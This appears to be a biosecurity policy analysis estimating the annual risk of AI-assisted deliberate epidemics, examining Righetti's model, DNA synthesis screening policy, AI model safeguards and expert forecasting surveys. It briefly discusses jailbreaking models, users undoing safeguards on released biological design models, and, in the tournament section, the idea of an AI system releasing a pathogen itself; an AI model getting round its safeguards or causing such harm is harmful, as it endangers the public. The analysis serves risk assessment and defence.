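
### Specialised design models

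Scientists use some AI models, trained on the sequences and structures of biological molecules instead of ordinary text, to predict what a molecule will do or to propose new ones. Righetti counts this help as virus discovery. It does not raise the chance of success in the laboratory, because somebody still has to make the proposed molecule.

A new design could even lower the chance of success in the laboratory. Scientists have already made known viruses and published their methods, but a new design may not work, and its maker would have to find that out by experiment. Righetti's discovery scenario leaves the number of capable people unchanged, which assumes that a new design is as easy to make as a known virus. If it is harder, the scenario overstates how many people could use the discovery.

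General-purpose models are also starting to do some of this work. Anthropic tests whether Claude can match skilled people at designing biological sequences, and whether it can beat specialised protein models at predicting the properties of new ones. Hong and colleagues point to newer biology-specific assistants that make fewer errors in analysing sequences and writing laboratory instructions. Those assistants would directly raise the chance of success in the laboratory by correcting the kind of planning mistake that stopped many of the trial's participants.

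## How do access to materials and safeguards change the estimate?

A person who can make a virus in a supervised laboratory may still fail to obtain materials, avoid detection or carry out the rest of an attack. Righetti's model accounts for these obstacles in its estimate of operational success. Leaving that estimate out would raise the annual probability of an epidemic in the coaching scenario from 1.1% to 3.8%.

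A separate number also lets a modeller represent an AI system that is good at laboratory advice but poor at planning, or the reverse. The modeller can also use it to account for safeguards such as synthesis screening, in which DNA manufacturers check their customers and the sequences they order. Many of the specialists Righetti interviewed thought these obstacles were much easier to overcome than the laboratory work, but they also pointed out that lone attackers are often incompetent and careless.

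### Rates from similar plots

There is no record of people who could make an epidemic virus and then tried to use one, so Righetti uses success rates from other plots. These come mainly from a database of 581 attempts by violent groups and individuals to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, of which 263 (45%) succeeded. The success rate was 26% for individuals, 20% for biological agents and 21% for individuals who pursued biological agents. This last group is the closest match, but it had only ten successes in 48 attempts, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 12% to 34%.

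Righetti also makes a rough calculation from four obstacles: obtaining the genetic material, obtaining everything else, avoiding the police, and releasing the virus. A method that engineers use to predict human error gives a failure rate of about 30% for unfamiliar, complex tasks. If attempts to overcome each obstacle fail at that rate, independently of the others, the chance of overcoming all four is 0.7⁴, or 24%, which Righetti rounds to 25%. The agreement with the database is weak support, because the 30% rate doesn't come from data on terrorism and Righetti chose how many obstacles to count.

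Other comparisons give a much wider range. Only two of 32 plots to assassinate a US president injured the target (6%), but few people are as well guarded as a president. Thieves succeeded in 18 of 23 elaborate heists (78%), but they had more resources than a typical lone attacker, and the cases may have attracted attention because they succeeded. In its 2025 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of science graduates could obtain the necessary genetic material. The median answer was about 10% if screening was not mandatory, though a large cluster of answers was much higher. Righetti treats the survey figure as a lower bound because the question covered all graduates, including those who could never have done the laboratory work.

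The database rate of 20% could be too high or too low. An attempt counts as successful once the attacker has the weapon, even if something goes wrong later, and failed attempts are less likely to become public. Both problems make 20% too high. But some of the recorded attackers must have failed because they lacked technical skill, which Righetti's model already counts under laboratory success. Counting those failures twice makes 20% too low.

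### Why laboratory success changes the odds

The estimate has to condition the probability of operational success on laboratory success, because people who manage difficult laboratory work alone are probably more capable and persistent than average, which also helps with the other steps. If laboratory success were mostly luck, no adjustment would be necessary.

An invented example shows how large the adjustment could be. Suppose that 5% of graduates are unusually able, with a 16% chance of laboratory success and a 60% chance of operational success. For the other 95%, the chances are 0.2% and 18%. The averages across all graduates are then about 1% and 20%, much like Righetti's figures for novices. But the able group accounts for four-fifths of the laboratory successes, so the chance of operational success among those who succeed in the laboratory is 52%.

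In the text, Righetti makes an adjustment of this size, to 50%, but the model uses 26%. Righetti doesn't explain the difference, but the report's detailed table gives a range of 10% to 70%. A lognormal distribution with that range as its 90% interval has a median of 26%, the geometric mean of the endpoints. The 26% may therefore come from Righetti's choice of distribution for the simulation rather than from a considered best guess.

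With 50% for graduates and others, the coaching scenario has three parts:

- PhDs: 150,000 × 40% × 65% × 0.3 per million = 1.17% chance of a release each year
- Graduates: 20 million × 11% × 50% × 0.06 per million = 6.6%
- Others: 200 million × 1% × 50% × 0.02 per million = 2.0%

A fifth of the 9.77% total is about 2%, compared with 1.1% in the model. The next table shows the same calculation for other values, including both ends of Righetti's range.

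| Operational success for graduates and others | Baseline annual probability | Coaching scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 0.15% | 0.9% |
| 26% (model) | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| 50% (text) | 0.19% | 2.0% |
| 70% | 0.22% | 2.6% |

The baseline hardly moves because most of it comes from PhDs, whose rate stays at 65%. The coaching scenario varies more than fourfold.

However, an operational success rate that is right for the baseline may be wrong once AI has helped many more people through the laboratory stage. Suppose AI adds ten percentage points to every graduate's chance in the invented example. The able group then makes up only 12% of those who succeed in the laboratory, and the operational success rate among everyone who gets that far falls from 52% to 23%. If the 23% rate applied to others, the coaching scenario would come to 1.0%. It would reach 2% only if AI also improved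 planning enough to keep operational success near 50%. Help with planning would then add about 0.9 percentage points to the annual risk, far more than the 0.2 points it adds if 26% is correct.

Forecasters also expect risk to rise less than laboratory success. Parry and colleagues asked what it would mean if a future laboratory trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, and respondents associated this with a doubling of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak. A plausible explanation for the gap is that novices account for only part of the baseline risk. In Righetti's model, making graduates and others five times as likely to succeed in the laboratory, with PhDs unchanged, raises the annual probability from 0.15% to 0.30%, also a doubling. Obstacles outside the laboratory can't explain the gap if the operational rate is fixed, because multiplying both the old and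 the new risk by 26% leaves the increase fivefold.

### What forecasters expected safeguards to achieve

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey asked participants to assume that AI had enabled either 10% or 50% of non-experts to make a living virus. In the 50% case, the median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 at 1.25%. Participants then considered two sets of safeguards. In one, the most advanced AI models had to be proprietary, with their parameters kept private, and have protections against jailbreaking (attempts to make a model ignore its rules). In the other, the major economies legally required DNA manufacturers to screen customers and orders.

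With both in place, the median estimate fell by about two-thirds, to 0.4%. This removed 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points by which the scenario exceeded the 0.3% baseline. The combined result was also close to the baseline in the 10% case.

The safeguards may offset less of AI's effect than the small gap between 0.4% and the 0.3% baseline suggests, because mandatory screening would also hinder attackers who don't use AI. The 0.4% should therefore be compared with the risk in a world that has the same screening but not the AI capability, which would presumably be lower than 0.3%. If that risk were 0.2%, AI would double it even with every safeguard in place.

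Righetti's model covers a narrower event, but it gives a rough idea of how effective the measures would have to be. Reducing its estimate for the coaching scenario by the same proportion as in the survey would bring it from 1.1% to about 0.36%. If the safeguards hindered everyone equally, they would have to stop 68% of attackers who would otherwise have succeeded. But PhDs need less help from AI and find the operational stage easier. If the safeguards stopped no PhDs, they would have to stop 86% of the graduates and others who would otherwise have succeeded. Two independent layers of protection could achieve this if each stopped about 62%.

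Real layers may not be independent, since people who get past one are likely to be more capable than average. Losing a layer also matters more when the others are weak. In the two-layer example, losing one would raise the share of graduates and others who get through from 14% to 38%.

Specialists have generally favoured a combination of measures. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 people from universities, companies and government. Participants considered safeguards on AI models necessary but insufficient, and saw some of the most practical opportunities outside the models, especially in synthesis screening. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the think tank CSIS, identifies the same two points of control as the survey. These judgements do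 not test the survey's 0.4%, since they come from the same fairly small field.

### Screening rules in late 2026

The survey assumed legal requirements across the major economies. The United States has moved towards such a requirement but has not yet adopted one. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces American screening to the mid-2000s, when private organisations developed software for manufacturers to use voluntarily. In April 2024 the White House made buying from compliant providers a condition of federal funding for life sciences research. An executive order of May 2025 then told agencies to revise or replace those rules, according to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office.

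The replacement came on 5 November 2026, fifteen months after the order's deadline. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify customers, screen orders with government-tested software and report any flagged orders. Researchers can lose federal funding for up to five years for violations. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

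The new policy is stronger than the 2024 rules, which relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves, but it applies only to people and institutions that take federal research money, and a future administration could revise it. How far it lowers a lone attacker's chance of success will depend on how many suppliers apply the same checks to all their customers. NTI wants Congress to extend screening to the whole market, and bills are pending in both chambers. A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would cover every provider that sells to American customers, with audits and adversarial tests, according to Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. The House bill, introduced on 31 August, is still in committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). In June, scientists, technologists and former White House officials called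 for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

Elsewhere, the UK published voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) reviews these efforts and one in New Zealand, and suggests that American rules may spread screening abroad faster than diplomacy because foreign manufacturers want access to the American market. Although such an incentive is easier to withdraw than a law, it would bring the world closer to the survey's assumption even without new laws in every major economy.

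The survey's 0.3% baseline was a forecast for 2028, by which time the new American policy should be in full force. Respondents had already allowed for the screening they expected by then, so the policy's effect can't simply be subtracted from the baseline. After the November announcement, an expert should raise the estimate if they had expected stricter rules and lower it if they had expected no progress.

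A legal requirement to screen also doesn't guarantee effective screening. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a report by the American think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), estimates that about 80% of commercial providers must screen before the risk falls meaningfully. The biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio aims for more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90% to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). The two documents are not independent, because Sentinel Bio helped to produce the IFP report.

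If the two targets were independent and attackers chose providers at random, meeting both exactly would stop 72% of attempts. Applying that reduction to graduates and others, but not to PhDs, would lower the estimate for the coaching scenario from 1.1% to about 0.5%. This is a rough guide at best, since attackers do not choose at random. But it also leaves out deterrence, and some people would not try if they expected a supplier to report them.

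### Safeguards on AI models

The survey's other assumption, that the most advanced models are proprietary and protected, is only partly true. The leading closed models do have safeguards. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) lists safeguards such as Anthropic's real-time checks on what its models write and Google DeepMind's formal thresholds for adding protections. Meta reported in April 2026 that its Muse Spark model refused 98% of requests related to biological weapons.

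An AI model's refusal rate can't be used directly in a risk estimate, because it measures the share of test requests the model refuses, while the estimate depends on the share of attackers who fail as a result. The share of attackers who fail could be higher than the refusal rate, because a project requires many answers and a few refusals at critical points might end it. It could also be lower if the test consisted mainly of obvious requests, or if an attacker could find the same information elsewhere. To estimate it, researchers would have to compare people using models with safeguards to people using models without them. In the eight-week trial by Hong and colleagues, the AI group had access to models without the usual filters, so the trial measured how much AI can help but not how much of that help safeguards remove.

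No general rule requires advanced models to be proprietary, and in late 2026 the best open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones. A developer cannot monitor or withdraw a model that people run on their own computers. CSIS reports that users can already undo some safeguards on released models that design biological molecules. A modeller should therefore treat the protection that closed models offer as partly a delay. If open-weight models reached a dangerous capability six months after closed ones, safeguards found only on closed models would limit access to that capability for just a tenth of the five years after it first appeared. The delay would still be useful if governments used it to introduce screening.

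Whether open-weight models have already reached the capability in question matters more than how long they lag behind closed models. With a lag of less than a year, they should now be about as capable as the mid-2025 models in Hong and colleagues' trial. That trial measured a modest benefit, a 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task, which is then a reasonable estimate of what someone could get today from an unmonitored model. Any larger benefit from the newest closed models depends on how well their safeguards work.

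The survey's 1.25% assumes that half of all non-experts can make a living virus. That is far beyond what that trial found, where only about 5% of the novices with AI completed the core tasks. Novices would probably do better with newer models, but neither the 1.25% without safeguards nor the 0.4% with them is an estimate of the current risk.

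## Would a release become an epidemic, and how many would die?

Even a release that gets past every safeguard may infect only a few people. How far it spreads depends mainly on the reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. If R is below one, each round of infections tends to be smaller than the last, and one case leads to a total of 1/(1 − R) cases on average, or five if R is 0.8. If R is above one, the outbreak can keep growing until immunity, changes in behaviour or public health measures bring R back down.

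An R above one doesn't guarantee an epidemic, because the first chains of infection can end by chance. Many infected people infect nobody, while a few infect many others. In one simple model of this variation, an outbreak that starts with a single case has a 1/R chance of dying out by itself, or 67% for an R of 1.5. Whether an epidemic reaches 10,000 deaths, the threshold in Righetti's model, also depends on how deadly the virus is. If it kills one infected person in a thousand, it has to infect ten million people to reach that threshold.

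### The 20% estimate

Righetti estimates that 20% of releases would pass that threshold, with a range of 10% to 40%. The estimate multiplies three rough factors: a 40% chance that known virus designs include one capable of causing an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks such a design, and an 80% chance that it then causes one. The product is 16%, which Righetti gives as about 20%. Using 16% would lower the hand-calculated baseline from 0.15% to 0.12%, and the coaching scenario from 1.1% to 0.9%. Righetti relied heavily on private conversations with experts and left out details that might be sensitive, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

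The 40% is the estimated probability that at least one known design can cause an epidemic. If none can, every release of a known virus will fail. If one can, each release has a separate 40% chance of doing so (50% × 80%). Because the same uncertainty applies to every year, the chance of at least one epidemic over fifty years of the coaching scenario is about 27%. Treating each year as an independent 0.9% risk would give 36%.

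The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey asked whether such a design exists, and both experts and superforecasters split into two groups. Righetti gave their answers little weight. Some respondents who gave probabilities above 95% cited past pandemics as proof, although the viruses that caused them would not necessarily cause a pandemic today. Many also seemed unsure whether to allow for public health measures, although they were meant to.

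A median is a poor summary of a split like this. If 11 of 21 people say 95% and the other ten say 5%, the median is 95%. If one person switches from 95% to 5%, the median drops to 5%, while the mean only moves from 52% to 48%. Readers can tell from the median which camp is larger, but almost nothing about the size of the other. With these invented answers and Righetti's other values, the 95% camp would put the baseline at 0.29% a year and the 5% camp would put it at 0.015%. The 5% camp's take-off rate would be 2%, well below the bottom of Righetti's range.

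Righetti also uses the same take-off rate for every attacker, but the median expert and the median superforecaster among the report's reviewers thought the rate would vary with the attacker's training. If it were 30% for PhDs and 10% for everyone else, the baseline would rise to 0.19% and the coaching scenario would fall to 0.8%. AI would then multiply the risk by about four instead of seven, because most of the people it newly enables would have the lower take-off rate.

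### How large epidemics get

Most epidemics are small, but a few are thousands of times larger, and these are too common to ignore. Statisticians call this a heavy tail and often describe it with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of exceeding a size x is proportional to x^(−α). A smaller α means a heavier tail.

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marani, Katul and colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, though they had death tolls for only 182. They left out later epidemics because vaccines and modern treatments had changed how epidemics end. They measured intensity as deaths per year per thousand people in the world, and found an α of 0.71. An epidemic ten times as intense is therefore about a fifth as likely, since 10^(−0.71) is 0.195.

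This rule only works above about 0.03 deaths per thousand a year, or 240,000 deaths a year in a population of eight billion. At smaller sizes the probability falls more slowly, and the full formula for the share of epidemics above intensity i is:

0.38 × (1 + 1.4 × (i − 0.001) / 0.0113)^(−0.71)

The 0.38 is the share of epidemics with more than 0.001 deaths per thousand people a year, which is where the curve starts. At today's world population, that rate is about 8,000 deaths a year.

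Marani and colleagues estimated how often large epidemics happen by combining the curve with the number of epidemics between 2000 and 2019. After a correction in 2023, they expect one as intense as COVID-19 every 129 years and one as intense as the 1918 pandemic about every 880 years. The original paper gave 59 and 400 years, which overstated the frequency more than twofold.

Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, used nearly the same curve to estimate average losses. With an α of 0.71, an epidemic ten times as deadly is a fifth as likely, so it contributes about twice as much to the average. The average is therefore infinite unless the curve has an upper limit. Human extinction is a natural limit, but Glennerster and colleagues chose a much lower one, 17.8 deaths per thousand people a year, based on the highest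 credible death toll for 1918. That would be about 140 million deaths a year today.

In their results, halving the limit cuts expected losses from deaths by about a third, and leaving extinction as the only limit multiplies them by 2.5. On their curve, only about one in 240 of the epidemics above the 8,000-death starting point reaches the limit, but those account for roughly a third of all expected deaths.

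Researchers disagree about whether the tail is this heavy. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, examined 2,500 years of data and concluded that pandemic deaths are extremely heavy-tailed. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) warns that the mean of such a distribution is so far out that one almost never observes it. But Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed earlier data and found the evidence for a power law inconclusive, because distributions with thinner tails could fit equally well. The record of a few hundred epidemics includes very few giant ones, so this dispute may not end soon. The heaviness of the tail has little effect on the chance of passing 100,000 deaths, a size the record covers well, but a large effect on expected deaths.

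### From 10,000 deaths to 100,000

Righetti counts epidemics with more than 10,000 deaths, while the Forecasting Research Institute asked about more than 100,000. To compare their estimates, we need to know what share of epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people also kill more than 100,000.

In a population of eight billion, 10,000 deaths in a year is an intensity of 0.00125 deaths per thousand people, and 100,000 is 0.0125. The full formula gives 0.37 and 0.20 for these thresholds, so the share is about 0.54. Using the exponent alone would give 0.195, which would make the converted risk almost three times too low, because both thresholds are below the range where that shortcut works.

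Righetti's own assumptions imply that a much higher share of epidemics, about 95%, would exceed 100,000 deaths. The model's 90% range for deaths in an epidemic is 100,000 to 10 million, even though the definition of an epidemic starts at 10,000.

| Method of conversion | Share above 100,000 deaths | Baseline | Coaching scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent alone | 0.195 | 0.03% | 0.2% |
| Full historical curve | 0.54 | 0.08% | 0.6% |
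| Righetti's range for deaths | 0.95 | 0.14% | 1.0% |

Only the last two rows are worth using. In them, Righetti's baseline for the larger event is 0.08% to 0.14%, compared with the survey's 0.3%. The survey's estimate is therefore about two to four times Righetti's, whereas the headline figures differed by a factor of two. The survey's wider definition, which includes attacks by states and larger groups, could explain the gap. Righetti suggests that laboratory accidents are part of the reason.

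The historical conversion also assumes that every epidemic lasts one year, because intensity is a yearly rate. If epidemics last two years, as Righetti assumes, the curve covers only those that kill more than about 16,000 people in total, and 70% of these kill more than 100,000. The 0.54 is therefore uncertain even for natural epidemics.

### Would a deliberate epidemic follow the same curve?

Nobody has a record of deliberate epidemics to use for comparison. Righetti considers natural epidemics a good proxy and expects deliberate ones to differ in two ways, with opposite effects on severity. Attackers might choose whatever is easiest to make instead of whatever is most severe, but they would be trying to cause harm, which makes the mildest outcomes less likely.

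The historical curve also comes from a world without most modern medicine. Glennerster and colleagues use recent data for the frequency of epidemics but assume that their relative sizes have stayed the same since 1600. If treatments and vaccines now stop medium-sized epidemics from becoming enormous ones, the curve overestimates the probability of the largest epidemics. One of Righetti's reviewers thought that vaccine development could be even faster than before if scientists knew the virus's genetic sequence from the start. But a weaker public health response could lead to many more deaths. Marani and colleagues cite modelling in which, without restrictions and other public health measures, COVID-19 would have killed up to eight times as many people in some countries.

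Survey respondents, especially the experts, gave human-caused epidemics a much lower probability of killing more than 100 million people than the historical curve implies. Righetti suggests that a virus that could kill that many may be far harder to design on purpose. That is plausible, but it is a judgement about something nobody has observed.

### Why 0.15% times 2.5 million becomes 2,000

Multiplying Righetti's central values gives 3,750 deaths a year, but the reported figure of 2,000 is the median of the simulated results. The two differ because the simulation multiplies skewed quantities.

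If two uncertain inputs are each equally likely to be 1, 10 or 100, each has a median of 10 and a mean of 37. Multiplying them gives nine equally likely results: 1, 10, 10, 100, 100, 100, 1,000, 1,000 and 10,000. The median result is 100, but the mean is 1,369, and the largest result accounts for 81% of that mean. A Monte Carlo simulation repeats this calculation with many more values and produces the same kind of gap between the median and the mean.

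The hand calculation of 3,750 deaths a year multiplies a median annual probability (0.15%) by a mean number of deaths (2.5 million). A lognormal curve with Righetti's range for deaths has a median of one million and a mean of about 2.7 million, close to the report's 2.5 million. The mean annual probability is roughly 0.35%.

| Annual probability | Deaths per epidemic | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Median, 0.15% | Median, 1 million | 1,500 |
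| Median, 0.15% | Mean, 2.5 million | 3,750 |
| Mean, about 0.35% | Mean, 2.5 million | About 8,750 |

The reported 2,000 is closest to the first row, while expected deaths in the ordinary sense are in the last.

Epidemics differ in size, and we also don't know their average size. An expected value should average over the differences between epidemics, so only our uncertainty about the average should widen the range of results. Righetti's range seems to describe differences between epidemics, since its endpoints come from past outbreaks of different sizes. If so, each run of the simulation should use the mean of 2.5 million, and the median result would be about 3,750 after all, while the mean would still be about 8,750.

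That mean depends on very large epidemics, which the model mostly leaves out. When Righetti compared several sources, most implied an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, but excluding epidemics with more than 100 million deaths reduced this to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Righetti's 2.5 million is in the middle of the first range, even though a lognormal curve fitted to the model's inputs gets only about 3% of its expected deaths from epidemics that kill more than 100 million people. The model gives these epidemics too little weight if deliberate epidemics are as likely to become that large as historical ones, but if the forecasters are right that they are much rarer when people cause them, the sources that include them are a poor guide to the average.

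Multiplying the two mean values also assumes that the probability of an epidemic and its death toll are unrelated. One reviewer thought molecular biologists with PhDs could cause 100 to 1,000 times as much harm as science graduates. If so, PhDs would account for most of the expected deaths even in the coaching scenario, where they make up only a fifth of the probability. AI's effect on experts would then matter much more than its effect on novices.

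## What do experts, forecasters and AI systems answer when asked directly?

In direct elicitation, a researcher defines an event and asks each respondent for a single probability, rather than building a yearly probability from parts as a chain model does. Respondents can use whatever evidence and reasoning they like. The researcher then adds a condition, such as an AI system passing a test, and respondents revise their numbers.

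Respondents can allow for state programmes, accidents and routes that no modeller thought to list, and they don't have to work out how each step depends on the others. But a single number doesn't show the reasoning behind it. One person might reach 0.3% a year by assuming that many people try and nearly all fail in the laboratory, and another by assuming that very few try but most succeed. If AI made laboratory work much easier, the first person's estimate should rise a lot and the second person's hardly at all.

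Righetti collected direct judgements from the report's eleven reviewers (six subject experts and five superforecasters) alongside the lone-wolf model. Their median annual probability of an epidemic was 0.1% in the baseline and 0.6% in the coaching scenario, compared with Righetti's 0.15% and 1.05%. The reviewers had read Righetti's numbers first, so the similar medians are not strong evidence. Their ranges are more informative. For the coaching scenario, the reviewers' 90% range ended at 3.3%, while Righetti's simulation went up to about 13%. The reviewers gave much less weight to the worst possibilities, which would lower the mean far more than the median.

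### Who took part in the 2025 survey

The Forecasting Research Institute looked for experts among the faculty of leading molecular biology laboratories, members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity, and researchers at think tanks. Of the 46 who took part, 27 had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 only in biosecurity and 8 only in laboratory biology. Most had a doctorate.

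An Effective Altruism Forum post, *there is minimal quality data on expert concern on engineered pandemics*, points out that the organisers invited about 1,500 experts and only 3% completed the survey. The organisers had told them to expect 5 to 15 hours of work. Experts willing to spend that long on a survey about AI and epidemics may be more worried about the subject than their colleagues.

Even a moderate bias of this kind would matter. Suppose experts who would answer above the median of 0.3% were three times as likely to take part as those who would answer below it. Half of the participants answered above 0.3%, so only a quarter of all invited experts would have, and the median among everyone invited would be lower than 0.3%. The bias could also lower the survey's median, if the people who know most about the danger were too busy or too cautious to answer.

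The Institute describes the superforecasters' results as similar to the experts'. This is one reason to doubt a large bias, because the Institute invited the superforecasters for their record in geopolitical forecasting, not for an interest in biology. But the superforecasters answered the same long survey about the same scenarios, and they may have deferred to what they knew of expert opinion.

The forum post favors a 2026 survey by Sabra and colleagues, in which 13 of 25 invited specialists took part. The participants were significantly concerned about engineered pathogens, though slightly less than about natural ones. The response rate is much better, but a level of concern can't replace a yearly probability.

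### What the thirteen scenarios did to the estimates

Participants revised their estimates for 2028 under thirteen scenarios for what AI could do. In scenarios that involved a test, they assumed that AI had achieved the result in the first three months of 2026. Some of the other capabilities raised the median expert's estimate about as much as AI matching the best team of virologists did.

These increases can't simply be added or multiplied when several conditions are met. The Institute thinks AI has probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. If experts saw both results as signs of the same ability, the second would add little to an estimate that already accounted for the first.

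The experts' median estimate was 1.5% if AI matched virologists on a troubleshooting test, but only 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a living virus. It is odd that the second estimate is lower, because that condition describes a far greater practical change. The difference may be noise in a panel of 46 people, or the experts may have treated the test result as a sign of rapid progress on many fronts.

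Righetti's model gives a rough check on the 1.25%. If half of all graduates and other working-age people could make a virus, and everything else stayed at baseline, the annual probability of an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths would be nearly 7%. For the survey's threshold of 100,000 deaths, converted as in the previous section, the probability would be about 4% to 6.5%, still at least three times the experts' answer. If "non-experts" meant only science graduates, the result would be 0.9% to 1.6%, which matches the survey well. The question therefore meant something very different to an expert who pictured graduate students than to one who pictured the general public.

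### Why a conditional answer is not an effect

Part of the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% may reflect the fast general progress that experts would infer from an early pass on the virology test, not the ability itself. An invented forecaster shows how far this can go. The forecaster sees a 10% chance that AI is advancing quickly, in which case the yearly risk is 2.1%, and a 90% chance that it is advancing slowly, in which case the risk is 0.1%. The overall estimate is then:

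0.1 × 2.1% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.3%

Suppose AI has a 63% chance of passing the test by early 2026 if progress is fast and a 3% chance if it is slow. The total chance of passing is 6.3% + 2.7%, or 9%. Once AI has passed, the chance that progress is fast rises to 6.3/9, or 70%, and the estimate becomes:

0.7 × 2.1% + 0.3 × 0.1% = 1.5%

These are the survey's two medians, but in this example the ability the test measures has no effect on the risk. Keeping the successful model off the market wouldn't lower the risk, because the danger comes from the other effects of fast progress. The experts surveyed presumably thought the ability mattered somewhat, but we can't tell from their two answers how much of the increase they attributed to it.

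A conditional answer can also understate a capability's effect. An early success on the test might alarm governments into requiring stronger safeguards, and an expert who expected that would give a lower number than they would for the capability alone.

A researcher could estimate the effect more closely by fixing the general pace of AI progress in the question and varying only the AI's ability in virology. Respondents would then have to imagine an AI system that was excellent at virology but otherwise ordinary, which may be too artificial for them to judge well.

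### The 2022 tournament

Three years earlier, the same institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts worked on 59 questions about dangers to humanity. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed and revised them within their own group, and finally argued and revised again in teams that mixed superforecasters and experts.

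*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* treats the tournament's results as the gold standard for estimating future biological catastrophes, because people with a forecasting record had debated with experts and had an incentive to do well. However, participants did not debate the most relevant questions. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* explains that the organisers worried that discussing how a pathogen could kill a tenth of humanity might generate dangerous ideas, so they asked these questions in separate surveys before and after the tournament, without requesting reasons.

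In the second of these surveys, the median forecast for a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen was 0.8% among superforecasters and 3% among biorisk experts. The 3% covers the whole period to 2100, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.3% from the 2025 survey. The table gives the tournament's figures as average yearly rates, using 28 years for forecasts to 2050 and 78 for forecasts to 2100.

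| Event | Period | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts | Average yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons kill at least 100,000 people | To 2050 | 0.19 expected events | 0 expected events | 0.7% and 0 |
| An engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity within five years | To 2100 | 4% | 10.25% | 0.05% and 0.14% |
| An engineered pathogen kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | To 2100 | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% and 0.04% |
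| An engineered pathogen causes human extinction | To 2100 | 0.01% | 1% | 0.0001% and 0.013% |

The 10% threshold is about 800 million deaths at today's population, 8,000 times the threshold in the 2025 survey, so it is unsurprising that the yearly rates of 0.01% and 0.04% are far below 0.3%. Those rates are also averages, which don't show change over time. A forecaster who expected biotechnology to become more dangerous would have put most of the risk in later decades.

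The first row is the closest match to the 2025 survey because it uses the same death threshold. The superforecasters expected 0.15 attacks by states and 0.038 by everyone else, or about 0.7% a year in total. That is more than twice the 0.3% from 2025, even though it excludes accidents and was given shortly before the release of ChatGPT. Either the 2025 panel was less worried for reasons unrelated to AI, or differences in wording and in the people asked can shift such estimates by a factor of two. States account for about four-fifths of the 0.7%. The remaining 0.14% a year includes terrorist groups but is still similar to Righetti's lone-wolf estimate.

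The biorisk experts' answers are hard to reconcile. Their median was zero for attacks that kill 100,000 people by 2050, but they gave a 10.25% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100. An expert who holds both views would have to expect the danger to come mainly from accidents, or mainly after 2050. The Institute also suggests that experts may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen itself, or may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes.

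Only seven of the fourteen biorisk experts who started completed the final survey, so the 3% is the middle one of seven answers. Eight of the original fourteen were graduate students. The organisers recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk, and they expect these experts to be more worried than typical specialists.

Experts and superforecasters disagree more as the outcome gets worse. The experts' estimate is about two and a half times the superforecasters' for the deaths of 1% of humanity, almost four times for 10%, and a hundred times for extinction. The choice of group therefore affects an estimate of extinction risk much more than an estimate of the chance of 100,000 deaths.

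The written reasons that teams had to compile in the main tournament show where people disagreed about smaller events. For most questions about biological weapons, forecasters started from a historical rate of zero, because they counted only attacks that had met the death threshold. Others wanted to include failed attempts, or cases where someone would have used such a weapon if they could have got one. Most teams thought technology would make dangerous pathogens easier to produce, but they disagreed about how hard it would be to make one that was both deadly and contagious. Many also doubted that states would want a weapon they could not aim.

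### Why the Delphi study's figure is so much higher

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report much higher estimates in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 272 AI experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Over three rounds from September to November 2025, the experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of these risks, they estimated at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe within five years if nobody took additional measures against AI risks.

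The estimated chance of catastrophe in the category that includes biological weapons was 21.0% (95% confidence interval 15.1% to 27.5%), or about 4.6% a year. With "pragmatic" measures by governments and organisations, the estimate fell to 12%, or about 2.5% a year. The 4.6% figure is about fifteen times the 0.3% from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey.

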